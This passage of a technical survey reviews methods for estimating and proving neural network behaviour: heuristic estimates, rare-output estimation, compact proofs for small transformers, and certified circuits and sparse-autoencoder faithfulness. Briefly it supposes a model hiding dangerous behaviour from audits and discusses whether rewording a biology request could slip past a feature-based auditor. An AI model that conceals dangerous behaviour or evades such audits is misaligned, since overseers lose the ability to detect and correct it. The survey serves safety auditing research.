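Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, a developer can also use them to train a network. Wu and colleagues tested this by training a "student" network with 8 units per layer to imitate a random "teacher" with 16, a method they call mechanistic distillation. At each step, the algorithm estimated the average difference between the two networks and adjusted the student's weights to reduce it. The student learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on samples that used a similar amount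 of computation per step. One likely reason is that the student's weights stop being random as it learns. Another is that sampling errors vary from step to step and partly cancel, while the algorithm's errors can keep pushing the weights in the same direction.

All the gains over sampling in these experiments come from networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Such networks are close to an ideal case for the presumption of independence, because no process has arranged the weights to produce any particular behaviour. The experiments show that reasoning from weights can beat sampling, which was far from obvious, but they are weak evidence about language models, whose weights come from long training.

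### An open contest on deeper networks

In 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, opened the problem to outsiders. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*, contestants receive the weights of a random ReLU network and a fixed amount of computation, and must predict the average activation of every hidden unit under Gaussian inputs. They may use sampling, analysis of the weights or both. The networks have 32 layers of 256 units, according to *predicting a network without running*, a blog post by the participant jamesrahenry, and the prizes total more than 150,000 dollars over two phases.

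At that depth, L/n is 1/8, so cumulant propagation is conjectured to fall behind sampling by another factor of 32 with each order added. The contest is therefore a hard test for the method as published.

The first phase had closed by 18 August, when the same participant published an updated survey of the entries, *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026). *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) documents one entry. On the 50 public networks, the entry's adjusted score was 4.2 times better than the contest's sampling reference, and its unadjusted squared error was 2.7 times smaller. It uses a faster way of multiplying matrices and a fixed set of input points, the same for every network, placed so that the average of any polynomial up to degree five is exact. As I read it, the gain comes from choosing inputs well and running the network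 efficiently, so it is not a success for mechanistic estimation. It does show that plain random sampling is a modest standard to beat, and that future comparisons should include the best alternatives.

### Rare outputs of small language models

Researchers have also tried heuristic estimates on trained transformers, with less success. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used models with one, two and four layers to test estimates of how often a chosen word piece becomes the model's top prediction on random prompts. They used eight kinds of prompt, such as Spanish text fragments or strings of hexadecimal characters, and drew each word piece in a prompt independently. From about 4.3 billion runs per case, they selected targets with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for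 ordinary sampling to produce most targets even once.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw prompts from a different distribution that makes the target more common, then correct for the change. If a prompt is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution, each success with it counts as 1/1,000 of a success. The simpler method adjusts the probabilities at each position in the prompt separately. The other changes an existing prompt one word piece at a time and can find word pieces that work only in combination. Both methods need to find prompts that produce the target.

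The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations and need no such prompt. The more sophisticated one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), works as follows:

1. It records the model's final activations on n random prompts.
2. It finds a direction in which a short step would make the target the top prediction.
3. It splits each activation into a part along this direction and a remainder, chosen so that the two are uncorrelated.
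4. It treats the two parts as independent, and combines every first part with every remainder.
5. It reports the share of the n² combinations that produce the target.

With 65,536 prompts, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, but a sorting trick avoids going through them one by one. Step 4 is the weak point, because uncorrelated quantities can still be closely related. In the running example, x and y have zero correlation, although x determines y completely. Combining values from different runs could pair x = 0.9 with y = 0.2, a combination the network never produces. QLD also starts from sampled activations, so it isn't fully mechanistic by ARC's working rule. The fourth method, a simple baseline, fits a Gaussian curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

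Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD beat the Gaussian baseline, which was barely better than naive sampling. Since naive sampling can't distinguish between probabilities this small, Wu and Hilton represented it by the best single guess for all targets. They measured the results with a loss that depends on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7 on this scale, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The margin over naive sampling is therefore a difference in loss and, unlike the factors reported for random MLPs, doesn't measure how much computation is saved.

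The ranking is also less secure because it relies on corrected estimates. Many estimates were exactly zero, which makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. Someone estimating an unknown failure rate would not have those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison with a loss that stays finite at zero and doesn't require correcting the estimates. They found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets, while QLD tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets.

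They also tested a new method that splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Twenty steps that each have probability one half, for instance, give a probability of about one in a million. The method starts with random activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, varies them and repeats. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it did better than all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well as QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, QLD did better because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method draws activations from a fitted distribution that treats the coordinates as independent, and they traced some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tails.

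The worst of these errors for a safety audit is an estimate of zero for a failure that does occur, so I would give more weight to the second comparison. But both studies cover only outputs of a single word piece, from models with at most four layers, on prompts that nobody would write. Harmful behaviour usually takes many word pieces, and sometimes a series of actions. Wu and Hilton still favour methods like QLD in the long run because they don't depend on finding a failing input. This advantage matters most if a model hides its dangerous behaviour.

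### Learned structure

ARC has also looked at a simpler trained network with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer of weights is random, and ordinary training adjusts only the second. Cumulant propagation is not expected to work here, because training the second layer can make the high-order cumulants the largest, and the algorithm would drop those.

ARC's alternative approximates the value just before the final activation function by a polynomial in the inputs. The explanation π supplies the polynomial's coefficients, which ARC believes an algorithm could learn while the network trains. The estimator then has to sum an infinite series of terms built from these coefficients. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, brute force is fast enough. For layers that are large but not enormous, ARC was still looking for an efficient method in 2025, though it reported substantial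 progress. Even a full solution would not cover networks with several trained layers.

Some evidence suggests that simpler estimates can be useful during training. Wu and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Fischer and colleagues used means and covariances to train small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. However, an estimate can be good enough for training without being more accurate than sampling, and recognising digits is an easy task. Other attempts to estimate the behaviour of trained networks involve very small models, such as a transformer that picks the largest of several numbers and the models in ARC's AlgZoo collection.

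Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a mixture of a structured part, which an explanation would describe, and a random part, which cumulant propagation could handle. Nobody has yet shown how to separate the two. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) researcher's best guess is that an explanation should be a compressed description of the weights, perhaps a series of short programs that could generate them. The researcher writes that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

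## Does understanding a network make proofs about it shorter?

In the running example, understanding the network shortens the proof, because anyone who recognises the absolute value knows to split the inputs at x = 0, which gave the shortest interval proof.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether understanding small trained transformers makes proofs about them shorter. A compact proof about a network is much shorter than checking every input. They first worked out how their transformers solve a task, then used that knowledge to prove lower bounds on accuracy over all possible inputs. General-purpose verifiers use no knowledge of what a network has learned.

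### How the transformer finds the largest number

The task, called Max-of-K, is to output the largest of K whole numbers between 0 and 63. The main experiments used K = 4, the largest value for which the researchers could check every input (64⁴, or about 16.8 million). They trained 151 models from different random seeds, showing each one fewer than 2.5 percent of the possible sequences. The models' average accuracy over all sequences was 99.92 percent.

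Each model is a transformer with a single attention step and no MLP, and it gives its answer at the last position. The design is so simple that multiplying the weight matrices together yields three 64-by-64 tables that determine almost everything the model does:

- The attention table gives the attention score of each number in the sequence, for each possible final number.
- The copying table gives the amount by which attending to a number raises or lowers the score of each possible answer.
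- The direct table gives the effect of the final number on each answer's score when it bypasses the attention step.

Two smaller tables describe the effect of a number's position, which hardly matters. Setting the positional part of the attention score to zero left the average accuracy at 99.93 percent.

The attention score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in size, almost regardless of the final number. The model exponentiates these scores to get shares of attention, so each number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one. If a sequence contained only 31 and 30, they would get 77 and 23 percent of the attention, while 31 and 28 would get 98 and 2 percent. The copying table then gives the highest score to the number that received the attention. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but the largest of four random numbers is that small in only about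 0.01 percent of sequences.

### How to measure a proof

Each proof consists of a general argument that a certain computation never overstates the accuracy of any model with this design, and a record of running that computation on one particular model's weights. The record is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the computation. They measure its tightness as the proven accuracy divided by the true accuracy.

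Two extreme proofs need no understanding of the network. One shows that the accuracy is at least 0 percent, which takes no computation and is useless. The other, the brute-force proof, gives the exact accuracy by running the model on every sequence, which takes an estimated 2⁴⁷ operations, or about 140 trillion.

Proofs between these extremes assume that whatever the explanation leaves out takes its worst possible value. This resembles an ablation test, except that the replacement value is the most damaging one instead of zero or an average. In the running example, someone who had explained only the first hidden unit would have to assume the second could take any value from 0 to 1, and could prove only that y ≤ 2.

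### The cubic proof

The proof is called cubic because the computation it needs grows with the cube of v, the number of possible values (here 64). It avoids running the model on every sequence by using the fact that attention takes a weighted average.

Take a sequence whose largest number is 50, whose final number is 31 and whose other two numbers are s and t. The model errs if some wrong answer scores at least as high as 50. Ignoring position, and after multiplying through by the total attention weight, the lead of a given wrong answer over 50 is a sum with one term for each number in the sequence:

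lead = A + g(s) + g(t),

where A combines the terms for 50 and 31. Suppose the model is right when both free places hold s, and also when both hold t. Then A + 2g(s) and A + 2g(t) are both negative. Their average is A + g(s) + g(t), so the lead is negative for the mixed sequence too.

The proof therefore needs to check only the 50 possible smaller numbers, one at a time, rather than all 2,500 pairs. If 48 of them pass, it certifies all 48² = 2,304 pairs made from those numbers. It handles position by assuming the worst possible order, which weakens the guarantee only slightly because position has little effect. It also computes the tables once and reuses them for every case.

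This reduces the computation to about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and the average proved accuracy is 95.3 percent. The reduction grows quickly with sequence length. For K = 20, checking every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues put at 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and proved an average accuracy of 88.4 percent, compared with an estimated true accuracy of 99.5 percent.

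### Sub-cubic proofs

To get below v³, a proof cannot check every combination of largest number, final number and third number. The sub-cubic proofs drop the third number because a number far below the maximum gets so little attention that its exact value hardly matters. Each proof uses a gap, typically between 1 and 5, and treats every number at least that far below the maximum as if it were as harmful as the worst of them. It counts sequences with a number inside the gap as errors. In the model that the researchers examined most closely, this alone excludes about 6.9 percent of sequences from those proved correct.

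A naive search for good gaps can take longer than the brute-force proof, although Gross and colleagues think a better search would be easy to write. The measured length doesn't include this search, because a reader of the proof only has to check that the chosen gaps work.

The proof also has to add effects from different tables without going through every combination of their inputs. Taking the worst case of each table separately may give the same number two different values at once, as the interval bound did with x in the running example. Suppose one term is between −10 and 10 depending on the largest number, and another nearly cancels it. Their sum is always close to 0, but adding their separate minimums gives about −20. The proof therefore moves the average part of one term into the other before taking minimums, so that only small deviations are bounded separately. Without this step, the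 proved accuracy falls from 70.2 to 34.9 percent.

Not multiplying out the tables in full shortens the proof further. The attention table has essentially one pattern, which is that larger numbers get higher scores. It is close to a rank-one matrix, meaning the product of a single column and a single row. Its largest singular value, which measures the strength of the main pattern, is about 620 times the next largest. A proof can compute this pattern quickly and bound the rest. Gross and colleagues treated the direct table in a similar way.

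They tried 102 strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. The table shows the average results for six of them.

| Proof | Understanding it uses | Work it avoids | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | None | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | Attention averages over numbers; order hardly matters | Running every sequence | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Small numbers get little attention; the direct path matters little | Going through triples of numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
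| Low-rank attention | Attention has one main pattern | Multiplying out the attention table | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Low-rank attention and direct path | The direct path is also simple | Multiplying out both tables | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Quadratic attention | What remains in each attention matrix is small | Multiplying the leftover attention matrices at all | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

At this model size, the last three proofs aren't noticeably shorter than the plain sub-cubic one, but the computation needed to check the attention part grows more slowly as models get larger. In the quadratic version, it grows only in proportion to the number of weights involved. The researchers found no comparable reduction for the copying table, which they still had to multiply out in full.

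### What the experiment says about understanding

Gross and colleagues also try to measure how much understanding each proof uses. They count the numbers needed to describe the model's behaviour if the explanation is correct. The count is 2³⁰ for brute force, one score for each of 64 answers on each of 2²⁴ sequences. It is about 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof, mostly the entries of the three tables, and between 2¹² and 2¹³ for the sub-cubic proofs. Proofs that leave fewer numbers unexplained are generally shorter. Some of this correlation is built in, because a proof has to check the unexplained numbers by brute force.

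The evidence on faithfulness depends less on the measure. Proofs that treat attention as having a single pattern give tighter bounds for models in which this is closer to the truth, even though the proofs are the same length. In the simplest version of these proofs, how closely the model fits that assumption accounts for about 41 percent of the variation in tightness. Across all strategies, however, proofs that use more understanding have looser bounds. These proofs compress the model more, and they assume the worst case for every imperfection in the compression.

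Understanding did make proofs shorter, by a very large factor in the first step, but the shorter proofs were also much weaker. The models fail on about 0.08 percent of sequences, while the cubic proof only establishes that they fail on at most 4.7 percent, a bound nearly 60 times the actual rate. Testing a typical model on 3,000 random sequences would show two or three failures, which is enough to bound the rate below 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence.

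Unlike the test, the proof identifies whole groups of sequences on which the model is certainly right, so anyone can recalculate the bound for a different input distribution. But an attacker could choose a sequence that the proof doesn't cover.

### Structureless noise

The large drop between the last two rows of the table comes from what the paper calls compounding structureless noise. The attention table is the product of four weight matrices. Once the researchers remove the main patterns from each matrix, the remaining entries are small and look random. The product of these remaining matrices is also small, but this is hard to prove without multiplying them.

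For example, suppose 100 errors each have size 0.1 and may be positive or negative. If the signs are unrelated, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 1 in size, because random sums grow with the square root of the number of terms. A proof that uses only the sizes must allow for all the signs being the same, which would make the total 10 in size.

Multiplying matrices increases the difference between the worst case and the typical case. With 32 hidden dimensions, each entry in the product of four matrices is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms. If the terms have equal size and random signs, the worst-case total is about 181 times the typical total.

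The leftover noise in the most closely studied model has much the same problem. Gross and colleagues asked how far the noise could move two attention scores in the same row apart. On the scale they used, increasing a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 6.9, so dividing by 6.9 expresses each bound as a difference in size:

| Method | Largest effect of the noise | Equivalent difference in size |
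|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out (the true value) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some matrices and bound the rest row by row | 7.94 | 1.2 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 | 6 |
| Bound all four matrices row by row | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four matrices | 2,732 | 396 |

The actual noise is too weak to reverse the order of even two neighbouring numbers, but a proof that uses the bound of 97 has to allow for the model paying more attention to 36 than to 50. The largest number exceeds every smaller one by more than 14 in only 37 percent of random sequences, which largely explains why the proof certifies an accuracy of only 29 percent for this model.

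More understanding would help if the noise had a hidden pattern, but it may not have one. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases no short explanation exists for why random errors don't build up across layers. They suggest replacing the worst-case bounds with heuristic guarantees about the typical case.

### The heuristic estimate for the same task

ARC, which funded the experiment, published an estimate of this kind alongside it. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) studied a model with the same design that finds the largest of ten different numbers. Wu estimated the model's soft accuracy, the average probability it gives to the correct answer.

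For each possible maximum, the method works through the model in four steps:

1. It calculates how the attention scores of the maximum and of a randomly chosen smaller number are distributed.
2. It converts these scores into shares of attention, treating the scores of the smaller numbers as independent.
3. It adds up the contributions to each answer's score, treating the contributions as independent.
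4. It calculates the average probability of the correct answer.

To keep the calculation short, the method represents each distribution by ten numbers, the averages of its lowest tenth, its next tenth and so on. The cubic proof assumes the worst values for position and other small effects, while the estimate uses their actual values and assumes that the effects are unrelated.

The trained model's true soft accuracy was 0.99990, and the estimate was 0.99992. The cubic proof established an average accuracy of 91.4 percent for K = 10. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the proof allowed repeated numbers and concerned the share of correct answers rather than soft accuracy, but the gap is far too large for these differences to be the main explanation.

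The close agreement is weak evidence that the method works, since guessing 100 percent would also have been off by only 0.0001. The method estimates a failure rate of 8 in 100,000, while the true rate is 10 in 100,000. A better test used 100 copies of the model, each with random noise added to every weight, which made their accuracies vary. The estimates followed the true accuracies but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Wu calls the performance somewhat satisfying, and reports that the estimator's performance played no part in choosing how to modify it. The draft doesn't compare the method with sampling that uses the same amount of compute.

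The estimate gives up the guarantee that the true accuracy is at least as high as the reported figure. For the damaged models, it overestimated accuracy on average.

The estimate also doesn't address the hardest part of the noise problem. It multiplies out the model's tables exactly, as the cubic proof does, and assumes independence only afterwards. It therefore shows that approximating error terms gives a more realistic answer than bounding them, but not that a heuristic argument can replace the compute-heavy multiplications that the shortest proofs were designed to avoid.

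### Proofs that exposed gaps in earlier explanations

Gross and colleagues say that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the models. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, a later study by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), had more success. It examined networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine two permutations. A permutation is a rearrangement of objects, and applying two in succession gives a third. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible pairs of inputs.

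Two earlier teams had explained the same kind of network in different ways. Chughtai and colleagues argued that it represents permutations as matrices and multiplies them. Stander and colleagues argued that its units respond to certain families of permutations, known as cosets. Both teams correctly described properties of individual units but did not fully explain how the units combine to produce the answer.

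The new explanation accounts for both sets of observations. The network's weights encode a small set of points in space that every permutation only rearranges. One common circuit uses five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. A circuit needs at least one hidden unit for each ordered pair of points, so this one needs at least 25. Another circuit of the same dimension uses ten points and needs at least 100 units, which explains why networks learn it less often, something that had puzzled the earlier researchers.

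To test the explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a proof. Their program takes a trained network and a description of the points that each unit represents, and builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. The idealised network is symmetric, so one run establishes its accuracy on all 14,400 pairs. The program then bounds the difference between the real and idealised networks for each pair. If this difference is smaller than the margin by which the idealised network favours the correct answer, the real network must also be right on that pair.

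The program's bound is valid even if the explanation is false. A false explanation produces an idealised network that differs greatly from the real one, so the proved accuracy is low.

On 100 trained networks, the proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for checking every pair. It established an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of them, but nothing for roughly half. The researchers found that many of the networks in that half did not fit the explanation. In some, a vector that should have been constant across units varied, and in others some of the required pairs of points were missing. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams had described, so those properties did not distinguish the networks that fit the explanation from those that did not.

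A proof based on the coset explanation gave a bound of 0 percent for every network. Interventions were a much weaker test of the explanation. Stander and colleagues had supported it by altering the network's activations, but the same interventions gave similar results on a network for which the explanation couldn't be true.

However, a weak bound is not strong evidence against an explanation, because translating the explanation into a proof may have weakened the bound. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their translation of the coset account may have been more pessimistic than necessary. A tight bound is much better evidence for an explanation, because a short proof is unlikely to achieve one unless the explanation captures most of what the network does.

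### Modular addition

Max-of-K models have no MLP, so they leave open whether compact proofs can handle a transformer that has one. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) addresses this question for networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2. Researchers had studied these networks for years and found a convincing algorithm for most of their parts, but they had treated the MLP as a black box, knowing what it had to compute but not how it did so.

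The answer involves numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up narrow strips. Each ReLU unit acts roughly like one strip. Mathematicians can bound the error of such an approximation without trying every input, and according to Wu and colleagues, the resulting bounds on the model's error take only linear time to compute. Filling in the missing part of the explanation made the shorter proof possible.

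### What limits larger models

All of these networks have a single layer and perform a task with a known correct answer. Gross and colleagues describe it as an open question whether the approach can scale, and argue that difficulties with the proofs come from difficulties in understanding the network. Current interpretations of language models are a poor starting point for compact proofs. Replacement models built from sparse features still get a great deal wrong, and a compact proof would have to assume the worst case for all of these errors.

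Better interpretation would not remove the noise problem. In the simple calculation with random signs, each additional matrix of width n that a proof leaves unmultiplied multiplies the ratio of the worst case to the typical case by √n. That factor is about 6 for the 32-dimensional models in the experiment and 64 for a width of 4,096. Real weights are not purely random, but a proof about a deep network can lose accuracy in this way at many more steps.

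Writing the proofs is another obstacle. Gross and colleagues had to prove new theorems about attention by hand, although they could reuse the theorems on every model with the same design, including 604 more with other values of K or a larger range of numbers. They point out that very few large software projects have ever been formally verified, and none is comparable to a large transformer. Their proofs also don't account for the difference between real-number and floating-point arithmetic, which they leave to future work.

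A safety claim would also need an exact specification, and a harmful answer from a language model is harder to define mathematically than the largest of four numbers.

ARC concludes that provable guarantees are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks, and sees the experiment as a starting point for alternatives such as heuristic arguments.

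## Can a verifier certify an interpretation?

Compact proofs use an explanation to show that a network performs well. A verifier can also check the explanation itself, by proving that it agrees with the network, within a stated tolerance, on every input in a set. Such a proof doesn't require anyone to define a cat or a harmful answer, because it compares the explanation only with the network's own output. For the same reason, the proof is no evidence that the network behaves well, since a faithful explanation of a dangerous network would also pass.

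In the running example, a verifier would certify the one-unit circuit ReLU(x) as a perfect match on [0, 1]. On [−1, 1] it would reject the circuit and could return x = −1 as a counterexample.

Researchers first ran checks of this kind on simpler explanations. *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (Ignatiev, 2020) reports on three popular tools that explain a single prediction by identifying the input features behind it. The predictions came from boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees. One such model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and one of the tools, Anchor, explained this by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. The dataset's entry for a toad has none of these either, but the model classifies the toad as an amphibian. A logical search over all possible inputs refuted most of the explanations from all three tools on four of five datasets. On the fifth,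 which concerns loans, only 3 percent of Anchor's explanations were wrong. The test is strict, because such tools are meant to explain a prediction only for inputs similar to the given case.

### Running a circuit beside its network

Hadad and colleagues applied the idea to circuits in neural networks. They choose a few inputs and a small region around each, and require that

|f_C(z) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every z in these regions.

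Here f is the network's output, f_C is the circuit's output when everything outside the circuit has fixed values, and δ is the tolerance. Verifiers take a single network as input, so the researchers place a copy of the circuit next to the full network, feed both the same input and treat the pair as one larger network. The forbidden outputs are those where the results from the two halves differ by more than δ.

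A circuit that matches a network at one input may not match it at nearby inputs. In the running example, the circuit ReLU(x) agrees exactly with the network at x = 0.05. But inputs within 0.1 of that point go as low as x = −0.05, where the network returns 0.05 and the circuit returns 0. The circuit therefore fails over this range if the tolerance is 0.01, because the outputs differ by 0.05.

A second guarantee concerns the values that replace activations outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues had shown how much a circuit's score can depend on the choice of these values. Hadad and colleagues hold the circuit's input x fixed and require the tolerance to hold for all activations that the rest of the network can produce on a stated region of inputs, rather than for one chosen replacement. The combined network now has two inputs. The full network runs on an input z that varies over the region,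 and its activations outside the circuit feed into the copy, which runs on x.

At x = 0.5, the circuit ReLU(x) passes with no error if z stays between 0.4 and 0.6, because the second unit is then always 0. If z ranges over [−1, 1], the error can reach 1. Choosing a region for z has replaced choosing an ablation, which makes the assumption explicit, but the result still depends on it.

### Results on small vision models

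To find a circuit, the algorithm starts with the full network and tries to remove one component at a time. It accepts a removal only if the verifier, α,β-CROWN, certifies the circuit that remains. The sampling-based version makes the same attempts but checks the tolerance only at the chosen inputs, three images per circuit. The components are single units in the handwritten-digit network and convolutional filters in the other three. A convolutional filter is a small set of weights that a network applies at every position in an image.

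| Images | Components in network | Average size, sampling | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the regions | Average size, certified | Average time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Airport runways | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

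Sampling took less than a third of a second on average for every network. The certified circuits hold throughout the regions by construction, but most of the sampled circuits do not, and certification adds only about one to three components. For the digits, the average certified circuit contained 4.1 units that the sampled circuit lacked, and lacked only 0.8 of the sampled circuit's units, so sampling found most of the units that the certified circuit needed.

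The sampled circuits were unlikely to do well, because the algorithm removes components as long as the error at three points stays within the tolerance, which can leave almost no margin for any other point. Sampling many points in each region, or searching the region for bad inputs, would be a fairer comparison and would still take much less compute than a proof.

For the classifiers, the guarantee covers only the score of the correct class. The circuit's score may differ from the network's by up to 2 for the digits and photographs and by up to 5 for the traffic signs, so a certified circuit can still choose a different label. For the digits, Hadad and colleagues also tried requiring the circuit to preserve at least half of the correct class's original lead over the runner-up. Of the sampled circuits, 73 percent met this requirement, so the size of the advantage over sampling depends heavily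 on the measure.

The size of the region matters even more. When the researchers increased its radius for the digits from 0.01 to 0.05, the average certified circuit grew from 16 to 29 of the network's 34 units. A circuit that large simplifies the network very little. Some of the growth may come from queries that timed out, because the algorithm can't remove a component without a proof.

The test with varying replacement values gave similar results. Depending on the network, 38 to 58 percent of the circuits found by setting the other components to zero passed, as did 33 to 63 percent of those found by setting them to average values. The certified circuits were about the same size as these or smaller, but for the CIFAR-10 photographs they kept 66 of the 72 filters and took 90 minutes each. The pass rates exclude checks that the verifier couldn't finish, which were 31 percent of the total for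 CIFAR-10.

### Four grades of minimality

The full network always matches itself, so a certified match is only useful if the circuit is small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal" and illustrate them with a toy network. It has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and six components:

- v₁ computes b.
- v₂ and v₃ both compute a.
- v₄ and v₅ both compute a XOR b.
- v₆ always returns 0.

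The output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The duplicates cancel, so the network returns b. A circuit matches if it also returns b on all four possible inputs.

| Grade | Condition on a matching circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks the match | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the match | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
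| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks the match | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No matching circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ shows why local minimality can mislead. Removing v₂ or v₃ alone breaks the match, but removing both leaves v₁, which works by itself. Hadad and colleagues use the first five components as their example of quasi-minimality, but removing any one of them breaks the match, so that circuit is also locally minimal. The full network is a clearer example, because removing v₁ breaks the match but removing v₆ does not.

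The toy network also shows that certification doesn't make an explanation unique. The circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} share no components, yet both are subset-minimal and correct on every input. One reads b directly, while the other computes a XOR b and then cancels a. Méloux and colleagues found the same ambiguity in trained XOR networks, and proving that outputs agree cannot resolve it.

Removing components one at a time leads to a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a matching circuit never stops it from matching. The toy network violates this condition, since v₁ matches alone but v₁ and v₂ together do not. Hadad and colleagues prove that three assumptions together guarantee the condition: the circuit has to tolerate changes to its input and to the replacement values at once, the replacement values come from a region that includes all the inputs, and activations recorded on different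 inputs can always occur together on a single input.

The last requirement is demanding, and the running example fails it because its two hidden units are never both active. Suppose that x lies either between 0.9 and 1 or between −1 and −0.9, the replacement values come from inputs in the same ranges, and the tolerance is 0.1. An empty circuit, with both units replaced, always returns a number between 0.9 and 1, so it passes and has a valid certificate even though it explains nothing. Adding the first unit makes the circuit fail, because when x = 1 and the second unit's value comes from the input −1, the output is 2. Hadad and colleagues obtained one empty circuit in their experiments and excluded it.

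The search for the smallest circuit uses blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every matching circuit must contain at least one. The size of the smallest selection that includes a component from every known blocking set is therefore a lower limit on the size of any matching circuit. For the digit network, testing groups of up to three units took thousands of queries for a single image. Some circuits found by simple removal had the minimum size, so under the condition about adding components, no smaller circuit could have passed.

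*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the discovered circuit stays the same under a limited number of changes to the dataset used to find it. This addresses the worry that a circuit is an artifact of the chosen examples, but a stable circuit can still be wrong. In the running example, a dataset of positive inputs would still yield ReLU(x) after losing a few examples.

### Paraphrases and the features of language models

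For large language models, researchers usually read features from a substitute, either a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, so the certificate has to cover that substitute. Ladner and Althoff first tested how stable the features are when a sentence is reworded. They took sentences from Wikipedia, picked one word in each that has many dictionary senses, and made minor, medium or major changes to the text before it. A minor change replaces one content word with a synonym, a medium change replaces all of them, and in a major change another language model rephrases the sentence.

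They then compared the 20 most active features at the chosen word before and after the change, using the Jaccard index. The index is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one list, so if 10 of the 20 features remain, it is 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives averages over all layers for five model families.

| Model | Autoencoder, minor | Autoencoder, major | Transcoder, minor | Transcoder, major |
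|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | not tested | not tested |

To get these numbers, Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for all the rewritten versions of each sentence, drew a box around them and searched the whole box, not just the recorded activations, for the point where the features overlapped least with those of the original sentence. Like interval bounds, a box ignores how the coordinates depend on one another. GPT-2's boxes have 768 dimensions, so many of their points may not correspond to any sentence.

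The same problem affects the paper's main illustration, a request that begins "Describe how someone could culture a sample". In Gemma 2, four of the eight strongest features at the word "culture" concern biology, and an auditor might block the request because of them. Ladner and Althoff searched the box for activations that suppress these features and found activations without any of the four. They present this as a case in which a trivial synonym, "somebody" for "someone", removes the features. The result shows that the features are fragile to small changes in the activations, but not that the sentence with "somebody" would get past the auditor.

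### Certifying the substitute

Stable features are also not sufficient. A substitute that reported the same harmless features for every input would be perfectly stable and useless. Ladner and Althoff therefore define a measure of faithfulness. A sparse autoencoder S is δ-equivalent to the model on a set of activations H if

‖h − S(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in H,

where ‖·‖∞ is the largest difference in any coordinate. For a transcoder T, the condition is ‖MLP(h) − T(h)‖∞ ≤ δ. The sparse autoencoder described earlier for the running example, with λ = 0.1, lowers each activation by at most 0.05, so it is δ-equivalent with δ = 0.05 for every x in [−1, 1].

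In real models, nobody can compute the smallest valid δ exactly, but a search for bad activations gives a lower bound and a verifier proves an upper bound. The check took only about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop, partly because it avoided tracking the autoencoder's very wide hidden layer explicitly.

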